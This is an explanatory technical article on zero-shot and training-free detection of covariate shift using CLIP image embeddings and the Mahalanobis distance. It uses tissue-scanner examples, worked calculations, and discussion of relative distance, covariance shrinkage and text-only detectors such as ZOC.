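# Zero-Shot Detection of Distribution Shift with CLIP Embeddings and the Mahalanobis Distance

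## What does it mean for CLIP to detect covariate shift without training?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. For example, when a hospital buys a new slide scanner, the type of tissue stays the same but the colour, sharpness and contrast of the images change, so the accuracy measured on the old scanner's images may no longer hold. The labels needed to detect a drop in accuracy often never become available, so many monitoring methods use only the inputs.

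One such method uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an OpenAI model that turns images and text into vectors. An operator collects images from normal conditions, called the reference set, runs them through CLIP's image encoder, and summarises the resulting vectors by their mean and covariance. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new image's vector lies from that mean, with each direction scaled by how much the reference vectors vary along it. None of these steps updates CLIP's weights. Definitions differ across the literature, and they determine whether the method counts as "zero-shot" and what a large distance detects.

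### How CLIP produces its vectors

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each ending in a projection that produces a vector called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same number of dimensions. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

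CLIP is trained on batches of N image-caption pairs. The encoders embed every image and caption in a batch, which gives N × N similarities. The loss raises the N similarities between matching pairs and lowers the other N² − N. With batches of 32,768, the model has to match each image to its caption among 32,768 candidates. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a much simpler baseline. Switching that baseline to matching made it a further four times more efficient. The matching objective rewards an embedding for any information that helps identify the right caption. It doesn't explicitly favour keeping or discarding traces of a particular scanner, so whether those traces survive in the embedding has to be tested.

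The same matching can be used to classify images. Radford and colleagues put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", embedded the sentences, and assigned each image to the class with the most similar text. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, their best model reached 76.2% accuracy, the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. The model did poorly on specialised tasks such as detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue.

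Specialised versions have since appeared. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied PathGen-CLIP, a CLIP-style model that other researchers had trained on 1.6 million pathology image-text pairs. They applied it, with its weights frozen, to Camelyon17, a public collection of tissue patches from five hospitals. Three hospitals shared a scanner type, and their 33,560 patches formed the reference set. The fourth and fifth hospitals each used a different scanner. The class descriptions were "An H&E image of a tumor patch" and the same sentence with "normal" (H&E is the standard tissue stain). Writing ẑ for the image embedding and t̂ for a text embedding, the model's probability of tumour is

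$$p(\text{tumour}\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\,\hat z\cdot \hat t_{\text{tumour}}}}{e^{\alpha\,\hat z\cdot \hat t_{\text{tumour}}}+e^{\alpha\,\hat z\cdot \hat t_{\text{normal}}}}$$

where α is a scale factor that the original CLIP learned during training, with a cap at 100. Suppose α is 100 and the two similarities are 0.30 and 0.28. The gap of 0.02 becomes 2 after scaling, and the probability of tumour is 0.88. If a new scanner narrows the gap to 0.005, the probability falls to 0.62, although the embedding may hardly have moved.

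### Which changes count as covariate shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. Their joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), or equally as p(y) p(x|y). *Any-Shift Prompting for Generalization over Distributions* (Xiao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) classifies shifts by which factor changes. Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the reference set, adds semantic shift, in which new classes appear. Xiao and colleagues treat this as an extreme form of label shift.

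| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | In the tissue example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A new scanner alters colour and contrast; the right label for each patch is the same |
| Label | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Sicker patients arrive, and tumour patches become more common |
| Concept | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | Pathologists adopt a new rule for what counts as tumour |
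| Semantic | The set of classes | No fixed factor | A patch shows something that is neither tumour nor normal tissue |

A detector that uses only images cannot detect pure concept shift, because the images do not change. Label shift does change p(x), since more tumour patches mean a different mix of images, so the detector cannot by itself distinguish a new scanner from a sicker population. Guan and Zhou removed this ambiguity by keeping every batch half tumour and half normal. The fixed p(y|x) in the definition of covariate shift is also an idealisation. A scanner that blurs away the cell nuclei would leave a pathologist unsure of the label, so both p(x) and p(y|x) would change.

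Researchers disagree about whether a covariate-shifted image should count as OOD at all. For CLIP-style models, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user names, so a tumour patch from the new scanner is in-distribution and should not be flagged. *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Heng and Soh, 2025) treats covariate shift as something an OOD detector should find, which means flagging the same patch, and introduces a benchmark of six altered versions of ImageNet to test this. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) gives a reason to distinguish covariate shift from new classes. A classifier can never correctly label an image whose class is missing from its list, but it may well be right about a familiar class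 in an unfamiliar style.

Papers also disagree about how much covariate shift affects CLIP. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) argues that pretraining data from so many sources could already cover deployment images, which would leave label shift as the main concern. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) holds that zero-shot classifiers lose accuracy when deployment images differ from pretraining images. An experiment on fruit supports the second position. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder classified 81.02% of a standard test set correctly, but only 51.25% of a set in unusual colours. Its predictions for yellow aubergines, for example, shifted towards lemon, although the correct label was still aubergine. Broad pretraining did not prevent this 30-point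 drop, though ResNet-50 is one of CLIP's smaller encoders and the result may not carry over to larger ones.

A hospital monitoring a model wants to know whether its images have changed since the model last performed acceptably. CLIP's pretraining data are the wrong baseline for this, and the hospital seldom has access to them anyway. Guan and Zhou therefore built their reference set from deployment images on which the model was working as expected. "Shift" then means a difference from those images, regardless of what was in CLIP's pretraining data.

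### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" broadly, to describe performance on datasets that the model had not trained on. Researchers in shift detection have since defined the term in different ways. Miyai and colleagues call a detector zero-shot if it uses no in-distribution images in training or at inference. Their definition allows extra training on other images and any amount of work on the class names. Heng and Soh call detection zero-shot if it involves no task-specific training.

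A Mahalanobis score meets Heng and Soh's definition because it requires no training, but it fails Miyai and colleagues' definition because it needs reference images to compute its mean and covariance. Two more exact terms resolve the conflict. "Training-free" describes methods that compute statistics from reference images without changing the weights, and "text-only zero-shot" describes methods that use class names and no reference images.

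For this reason, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, distinguish their Mahalanobis method from zero-shot methods. They tested three CLIP-style models on breast-cancer patches with three classes: dividing cells, cells that only look as if they are dividing, and background tissue. Using class names, the models classified between 22% and 31% of patches correctly, which is worse than guessing evenly among the classes. Accuracy rose to between 81% and 84% when they used labelled reference images and assigned each patch to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance. As they acknowledge, the comparison is uneven because only the second method used labelled images from the dataset. Still, the results suggest that the image embeddings contained the information needed to separate the classes, and that matching them to class names did not recover it. A detector that depends on those names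 would therefore be at a disadvantage on such images.

The Mahalanobis score requires one pass of the reference set through the encoder and a few megabytes of stored statistics. At a new site, somebody must first gather images and decide that they represent normal conditions, whereas a text-only method can run on the first day.

### One image, a batch, or a loss of accuracy

Papers often use "shift detection" for three different tasks, and success at one does not imply success at the others. Once the new scanner is running, an operator might want to know whether a particular patch looks unusual and should go to a pathologist, whether this week's patches as a group differ from the reference set, or whether the model now makes more mistakes.

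Covariate shift is far easier to detect in a batch than in a single image. If the scanner raises every patch's score by a fifth of the standard deviation among reference patches, ordinary variation hides the change in any one patch. But the average over 400 independent patches has a standard deviation only a twentieth as large, so the same change is four times the standard deviation of the average. The real gain is smaller because patches from one slide resemble each other and so are not independent.

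Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each new hospital, computed a shift score for each batch, and divided it by a baseline, the average score of batches redrawn from the reference set. With Mahalanobis distance, the fourth hospital scored about 130 times the baseline and the fifth about 270 times. Because the baseline compares the reference set with samples of itself, it contains little beyond sampling noise, and almost any real change will produce a very large multiple. A multiple of 130 therefore does not mean that a single patch lies 130 times farther out than normal.

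Accuracy followed a different pattern. At the fourth hospital, the probability that the model ranked a random tumour patch above a random normal one fell by about 0.25. At the fifth, where the Mahalanobis shift was twice as large, it rose slightly. Guan and Zhou call shifts that lower a model's performance harmful and all others benign. Forty batches from two hospitals amount to only two cases, which is too few to estimate how often shifts are benign but enough to show that a larger distance does not always mean a larger drop in performance.

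One explanation is that the classifier's odds of tumour against normal depend only on α ẑ · (t̂_tumour − t̂_normal), and so on the image embedding's position along the direction that separates the two descriptions. The Mahalanobis distance uses all 512 dimensions of PathGen-CLIP's embeddings. A scanner can therefore move embeddings far at right angles to that direction, increasing the distance without changing any prediction.

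That argument holds because PathGen-CLIP was monitoring itself, using the same embedding for the shift score and the diagnosis. In other systems, a CLIP-style model monitors a separate network. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, consider such monitors for driving systems, where an unknown object on the road is a semantic shift and a change of lighting is a covariate shift. The shift score is less closely tied to error in these systems. When CLIP monitors itself, an image change that doesn't affect the embedding doesn't affect the prediction either. But a separate driving network may make errors on fine sensor noise that CLIP's embedding discards, or easily handle a change of style that moves the embedding a lot. Evidence from self-monitoring therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it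 for another model.

### AUROC and FPR95

Studies of single-image detection mostly report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random shifted image scores higher than a random reference image. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95, for which lower is better, is the share of shifted images accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of reference images. The "positive" in its name, false positive rate, means "accepted as normal".

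Suppose 20 reference patches have squared distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five patches from the new scanner have squared distances 8.5, 15.5, 21, 24 and 30. Pairing each reference patch with each shifted patch gives 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The shifted patch has the larger distance in 8 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 83 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 19.5 accepts 19 of the 20 reference patches, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five shifted patches, so FPR95 is 40%.

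AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas FPR95 measures errors at a single threshold, so one can improve without the other. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested the original CLIP with ImageNet as the reference set and images of similar but new classes as the OOD data. Switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC from 0.599 to 0.640, but FPR95 stayed at 80%. An operator using the FPR95 threshold would therefore have missed four in five new-class images with either distance.

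## How is the Mahalanobis distance computed on CLIP embeddings?

AUROC and FPR95 both require one score per image. An operator computes this score with the Mahalanobis distance in four steps, the first three of which happen once, before monitoring begins.

1. Run the N reference images through the image encoder. Image i becomes an embedding $z_i$ of d numbers, where d is 512 for PathGen-CLIP and 768 for CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder.
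2. Average the embeddings of each class k to get its mean $\mu_k$. Then compute a single covariance matrix Σ for all K classes from the deviations of the embeddings from their own class means.
3. Invert Σ.
4. Embed the new image in the same way, compute the squared distance of its embedding z from every class mean, and keep the smallest.

Writing $y_i$ for the label of image i, $\delta_i$ for the deviation of its embedding from its own class mean, and $N_k$ for the number of reference images in class k, steps 2 to 4 are

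$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}z_i,\qquad \delta_i=z_i-\mu_{y_i},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\,\delta_i^\top$$

$$D_k^2(z)=(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k),\qquad s(z)=\min_k D_k^2(z)$$

The diagonal of a covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how each pair of coordinates varies together. For the tissue patches there would be two means, one for tumour and one for normal tissue, and one 512 × 512 matrix. This matrix is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, so the gap between the tumour and normal means does not count as spread. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns against confusing it with the covariance of the whole dataset. Some versions add a step before the fit, such as rescaling every embedding to length one, which *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) recommends. The embeddings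 of new images must then go through the same step.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought this score to deep neural networks. They worked with ordinary image classifiers, whose last layer computes one linear score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Their argument for the distance runs as follows. Suppose the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian (a multivariate bell curve) with mean $\mu_k$ and the shared covariance Σ, and that class k makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data. Bayes' rule then gives

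$$\log p(k\mid z)=\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\,\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k+c(z)$$

where c(z) is the same for every class. Apart from c(z) the expression is linear in z, which is exactly the form of a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian within each class.

That argument is only suggestive. The term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which grows as z moves away from all the classes at once, is part of c(z) and cancels when the classifier compares classes. A classifier can therefore be accurate whatever the distribution of its features, so its accuracy is not evidence that the distances are right. The argument is even weaker for CLIP, because its encoder was not trained with a softmax layer over the operator's classes. The case for using the distance on CLIP therefore has to rest on experiments.

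Lee and colleagues tested the distance on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. The distance reached an AUROC of 0.939 and an FPR95 of 45%, compared with 0.899 and 68% for the network's highest class probability. Their best results, an AUROC of 0.991 and an FPR95 of 4%, required two additions. They slightly altered the pixels of each test image to bring it closer to its nearest class, and they combined distances from several layers using weights learned on validation images. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) applied the four-step version to CLIP without either addition.

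### A sum over directions

The formula is easier to interpret in a different set of axes. A covariance matrix has d eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$, which are directions at right angles to each other along which the data vary independently in the sense of having no correlation. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along $v_j$. If all the eigenvalues are positive, then

$$\Sigma=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j v_jv_j^\top \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Sigma^{-1}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\lambda_j}v_jv_j^\top$$

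and putting the second expression into the distance gives

$$D_k^2(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\left(v_j^\top(z-\mu_k)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The squared distance is a sum of squared deviations, each divided by the variance in its direction. A deviation of three standard deviations adds 9 to the total in any direction, but a deviation of a fixed absolute size adds much more where the reference images vary little. For example, a deviation of 0.02 adds 0.04 along a direction with standard deviation 0.1, and 4 along one with standard deviation 0.01. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) starts from this weighting to study why the distance suits some encoders better than others.

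The distance is also an ordinary Euclidean distance in disguise. Take any matrix W with $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$, for instance the one that projects onto each $v_j$ and divides by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. Then

$$D_k^2(z)=(z-\mu_k)^\top W^\top W(z-\mu_k)=\lVert Wz-W\mu_k\rVert^2$$

Multiplying by W is called whitening, and it leaves the deviations from the class means uncorrelated, with variance one in every direction. Bolluyt and Comaniciu explain their method using the equivalence between Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance after whitening. This is also convenient in software, since the operator can whiten the class means once and then compute the Euclidean distance from each whitened image embedding to them. As *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) points out, W is not unique, because RW works equally well for any rotation R. The choice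 doesn't affect the distances, since rotations preserve lengths.

Whitening also fixes the average score of the reference images. If every $z_i$ is measured from its own class mean, then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu_{y_i})=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=d$$

In 512 dimensions, the reference images therefore have an average squared distance of exactly 512 from their class means, whatever their distribution. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) showed that earlier work had mistaken a consequence of this identity for evidence that CLIP embeddings are Gaussian. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) reports a mean whitened length of 22.26 for images, close to √512 ≈ 22.63. This is not necessarily evidence of a Gaussian distribution either, because if the whitening statistics come from the same images, the mean length will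 be close to √512 for any distribution whose lengths vary little.

The meaning of the score depends on whether the embeddings are Gaussian. If they are, the negative log-density at z is half the squared distance plus a constant, so the distance measures exactly how improbable an image is. Ahnouch and Elaachak compared embeddings from six encoders, four of them versions of CLIP, with artificial Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance. The whitened lengths of the real embeddings varied 5.9 to 7.6 times as widely as those of the Gaussian data. An operator can still rank images by distance, but should set the alarm threshold from real images because a Gaussian table would not give the right probabilities.

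### The class-free distance and the relative distance

The simplest variant ignores classes. It fits one Gaussian to all the reference embeddings, with the overall mean $\mu_0$ and the total covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$D_0^2(z)=(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),\qquad \Sigma_0=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu_0)(z_i-\mu_0)^\top$$

The two covariances differ by the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B,\qquad B=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}(\mu_k-\mu_0)(\mu_k-\mu_0)^\top$$

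Along directions that separate the classes, the class-free distance divides by a larger variance and so responds less to a shift.

This may matter little when the new images come from a very different source. Ahnouch and Elaachak fitted the class-free distance to CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of 2,500 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. It distinguished a separate block of COCO photographs from images in other collections with an average AUROC of 0.895. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as reference data and the similar but distinct classes of CIFAR-10 as OOD data. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the class-free distance had an AUROC of 0.529, close to chance, while the distance to the nearest class mean reached 0.749.

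Ren and colleagues went on to combine the two. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the class-free distance from the distance to the nearest class:

$$R(z)=\min_k\left[D_k^2(z)-D_0^2(z)\right]$$

If $p_k$ is the Gaussian for class k and $p_0$ the Gaussian for all the data, then $\log p_k(z)-\log p_0(z)$ equals $-\tfrac12\left[D_k^2(z)-D_0^2(z)\right]$ plus a constant. The relative distance is therefore a log-likelihood ratio, up to a negative factor and a constant, and it is low when the Gaussian for some class fits the image much better than the Gaussian for all the data.

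They demonstrated the benefit of the relative distance in a simulation with 1,024 coordinates. Two classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first coordinate and 0 in all the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. The OOD points had means of −3 and +3 in the first coordinate and matched the classes in the rest. Each OOD mean lies 2/0.25 = 8 standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds 64 to the squared distance. But the other 1,023 coordinates add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every point, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation makes the added 64 harder to detect, and the AUROC was only 0.83. The class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical in those coordinates, so their contributions cancel in the relative distance, and the AUROC rose to 1.

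The relative distance also helped with CLIP. With CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Ren and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.818 by switching to it. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.912. Adaloglou and colleagues found an average gain of 0.108 over four pairs of datasets with ViT-G/14, a much larger CLIP-style model. In all of these tests, the OOD images showed new classes. The cancellation can do harm when the classes stay the same, as they do with a new scanner.

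### A shift that the relative distance misses

For example, two equally frequent classes in two dimensions might have means (√3, 0) and (−√3, 0) and share the covariance diag(1, 0.01), the diagonal matrix with variances 1 and 0.01. The overall mean is then (0, 0). The separation between the class means adds a variance of 3 along the first axis and none along the second, so the covariance of all the data is diag(4, 0.01).

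Now suppose an image moves from the first class mean to (√3, 0.5). The standard deviation along the second axis is 0.1, so the image has moved five standard deviations. Its squared distance to its class is 0.5²/0.01 = 25, and its class-free distance is (√3)²/4 + 0.5²/0.01 = 25.75, so its relative distance is 25 − 25.75 = −0.75. An image that stays at the class mean has the same relative distance, because its squared distance is 0 and its class-free distance is 0.75. The last row of the table shows an image that moves five standard deviations along the first axis instead.

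| Position of the image | Distance to nearest class | Class-free distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the class mean, (√3, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Five standard deviations along the second axis, (√3, 0.5) | 25 | 25.75 | −0.75 |
| Five standard deviations along the first axis, (√3 + 5, 0) | 25 | 11.33 | 13.67 |

The relative score cannot detect a shift along a direction in which the classes do not differ. If a new scanner moved every embedding by 0.5 along the second axis and changed nothing else, the relative distance would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This result follows from the model, not from an experiment. How often real scanners or weather conditions move CLIP embeddings in such directions would have to be measured.

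The same algebra shows that the relative distance depends on at most K − 1 directions of the whitened embedding, where K is the number of classes. Whitening all the embeddings with Σ leaves the distances unchanged, and the K class means then differ along at most K − 1 directions. In every direction orthogonal to these, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian have the same mean and a variance of one, so their contributions cancel. With a reference set of tumour and normal patches, the relative distance depends on only one direction out of 512, and with a single class it is zero for every image. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it can depend on all 512. Good results for the relative distance on ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to its performance in a hospital with two tissue classes.

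Whether the blindness is a fault depends on the operator's aim. A shift in one of the blind directions increases the distance to every class mean by the same amount, so the nearest class stays the same. An operator who classifies by nearest class mean might therefore prefer not to be alerted to it, but one who wants to know whether the images have changed needs the ordinary distance.

### Fitting without labels

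Estimating the class means and the shared covariance requires labelled reference images, which a hospital may not have. Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Covariance-aware Scoring* that unlabelled embeddings determine the total spread, but not how much of it lies within classes and how much between them. Their method, which adapts CLIP's classifier to new data, uses only the total spread. A detector can do the same by using the class-free distance.

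The drawback of using one Gaussian is that it treats the space between classes as normal. In the two-class example, the point (0, 0) lies halfway between the class means, √3 standard deviations from each, so its squared distance to the nearest class is 3. Its class-free distance is 0, the lowest possible value, even though few reference images lie near it.

A second option is to find groups with k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The centres then replace the class means. Adaloglou and colleagues tried this on CLIP ViT-G/14, with the number of centres set to the true number of classes, and compared it with scores that use labels. The table gives the AUROC of each method for four pairs of datasets, with the reference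 set first. ImageNet-O and NINCO contain images of objects outside the ImageNet classes.

| Score | Labels | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ImageNet-O | ImageNet, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to nearest k-means centre | None | 0.728 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.807 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest reference image | None | 0.876 | 0.982 | 0.880 | 0.840 |
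| Mahalanobis distance to nearest class mean | True | 0.731 | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.815 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | True | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.924 | 0.893 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance after a trained linear layer | CLIP's predictions | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.919 | 0.884 |

Using k-means clusters in place of labels lowered the ordinary distance's score by less than 0.02 in every column, so missing labels were not its main problem on these tests. Finding the most similar reference image, which needs neither labels nor a covariance, scored higher than the ordinary distance in three of the four columns and matched it in the other. K-means also uses no information about which groups the operator has in mind. If slides from two laboratories differ more than tumour and normal tissue do, the clusters may separate the slides by laboratory instead of tissue type.

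The third option is to have CLIP classify the reference images by class name and to use these predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, in place of $y_i$ in the formulas. The method in the last row of the table is similar, and its performance nearly matches that of the relative distance with true labels. But Adaloglou and colleagues used the pseudo-labels to train a linear layer on top of CLIP before they computed the distance. Their method is therefore not training-free, and its result does not show how well pseudo-labels would work in the formulas alone.

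Each image with a wrong pseudo-label pulls a class mean towards another class and adds some of the difference between classes to Σ. If the labels were random, every class mean would lie close to the overall mean, Σ would be close to $\Sigma_0$, and the relative distance would be near zero for all images. Tamang and colleagues limit this effect by giving an uncertain image partial membership of several plausible classes instead of a single label.

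Accuracy is an imperfect test of pseudo-labels, though, because only the grouping enters the formulas. A model that always swapped the labels "dividing cells" and "background" would produce the same distances as one that labelled every patch correctly. The class names that worked so badly for Bolluyt and Comaniciu on breast-cancer patches could in principle still have produced useful groups, but an operator can't check this without some labelled patches.

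### Why 512 dimensions need many images

A 512 × 512 covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 separate entries to estimate. If N − K is below 512, the reference embeddings do not vary around their class means in every direction. Some eigenvalues of Σ are then zero, so Σ has no inverse and the distance is undefined.

Having just enough images to invert the matrix is not enough either. The estimate adapts to the accidents of the reference set, and its smallest eigenvalues tend to come out too small. Inversion turns them into weights that are too large, and new images from the very same source land too far out. For independent Gaussian data and the class-free distance, standard theory gives the expected squared distance of a new, unshifted image as

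$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_0^2(z_{\text{new}})\right]=d\,\frac{N+1}{N-d-2}$$

when N is larger than d + 2. With d = 512 the formula gives the following values.

| Reference images | Average squared distance of the reference images | Expected squared distance of a new, unshifted image |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 512 | 3,578 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 1,055 |
| 2,500 | 512 | 645 |
| 5,000 | 512 | 571 |
| 33,560 | 512 | 520 |

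With 1,000 reference images, an ordinary new image is about twice as far from the mean as the images used for the fit. Comparing the two would falsely suggest a shift, so the images that define a normal score must be different from those used to compute the mean and covariance. With as many images as Guan and Zhou's reference set (last row), the error would be under 2%, though their true error could be larger because patches from one slide are not independent.

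Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, showed that the estimation error also hides real shifts. In one simulation with 2,000 dimensions and two classes of 1,000 reference points each, the Mahalanobis distance detected shifted points with an AUROC of about 0.5. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, scored above 0.8 on the same data. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis distance came close to the local outlier factor.

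Sharing one covariance matrix between classes is itself a remedy, because every image then contributes to the same estimate. Maciejewski and colleagues measured the gap between the distances of training and test images on a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The gap, expressed as a test statistic, averaged 40 with a separate covariance for each class and 9 with a shared one. Despite the smaller gap, the shared covariance was worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images as OOD, with an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.859 for separate covariances and 0.874 for plain Euclidean distance. A diagonal covariance, which keeps the variances and drops all correlations, also gave mixed results, and they concluded that no version was best everywhere. Their networks were conventional classifiers, so the ranking may differ for CLIP.

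The usual remedy on CLIP embeddings is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a much simpler matrix. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), which applies Mahalanobis distances to a different problem, gives the widely used form due to Ledoit and Wolf:

$$\Sigma_\rho=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma+\rho\,\bar\lambda I,\qquad \bar\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}$$

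Here I is the identity matrix, $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance over all directions, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, while each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ becomes $(1-\rho)\lambda_j+\rho\bar\lambda$, which moves it toward $\bar\lambda$. Since no eigenvalue can be lower than $\rho\bar\lambda$, the matrix has an inverse whenever ρ is above zero, and no direction can have a weight above $1/(\rho\bar\lambda)$. At ρ = 1 all directions have equal weight, and the distance becomes Euclidean up to a constant factor.

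Suppose the average variance is 1 and one direction has an estimated variance of 0.001. Without shrinkage, its weight is 1,000. With ρ = 0.1, its variance becomes 0.1009 and its weight about 10. If the true variance is 0.01, the correct weight is 100. Shrinkage has then removed a large overestimate, but it has also cut the weight well below the correct value, so a genuine shift in that direction will be harder to detect.

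Shrinkage has only a downside in the two-class example, because the covariance there is known exactly. The average variance is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505. With ρ = 0.1, the variance along the second axis rises from 0.01 to 0.0595, and the squared distance of the image at (√3, 0.5) falls from 25 to 4.2. Shrinkage therefore helps only to the extent that the estimates of the small variances are unreliable, and the best ρ falls as the reference set grows. Bolluyt and Comaniciu instead drop the low-variance directions, which would remove this shift from the score.

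The same problem arises in CLIP classifiers. *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation* (2024) builds a classifier from class means and a shared covariance, and uses a shrinkage estimator because the plain inverse is biased and may not exist. *LE-GDA* (2026) adds a ridge to Σ, which is a multiple of the identity matrix proportional to the trace of Σ. With a matching ρ, Ledoit and Wolf's formula gives the same matrix up to a constant factor, so both methods rank images by distance to the nearest class in the same order.

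Ledoit and Wolf's method calculates the amount of shrinkage, ρ, from the reference embeddings alone, whereas *LE-GDA* chooses its ridge by performance on validation data. Ledoit and Wolf's method suits a monitoring system better because the operator has no shifted images to tune on when fitting the covariance. A ridge chosen for classification accuracy may also work poorly for detection, because the directions that separate tumour from normal tissue are not necessarily those in which a new scanner moves the embeddings.

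## What can be detected with no reference images at all?

A text-only zero-shot detector does not need to estimate a covariance, because it compares images with class names instead of reference images. Researchers built these detectors to find new classes, and covariate shift affects their scores only indirectly.

### From candidate labels to maximum concept matching

CLIP's zero-shot classifier gives every image a name from its list. If the list is "dog", "cat" and "car", it labels a photograph of a boat as one of the three. As an early remedy, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, 2021) added candidate names for the unknown classes and scored each image by the total probability of those candidates. If "boat" is one of them, the photograph gets a high score.

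Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, objected that nobody has such names in a real deployment. Their method, ZOC, generates candidates from each image instead. It adds a text decoder to CLIP's image encoder and trains the decoder on the captions of COCO photographs. For a new image, the decoder produces a description word by word, and ZOC keeps the most probable few words at every position. It adds these candidates to the set $Y_s$ of known class names and applies CLIP's softmax to the whole list. The score is the probability that goes to the candidates:

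$$S_{\text{ZOC}}(x)=1-\sum_{y\in Y_s}p(y\mid x)$$

In one example, the known classes were airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the image showed a boat. The generated words did not include "boat", but others fitted the image better than the known class names did, so the score was high. ZOC needs no reference images, but its decoder has to be trained.

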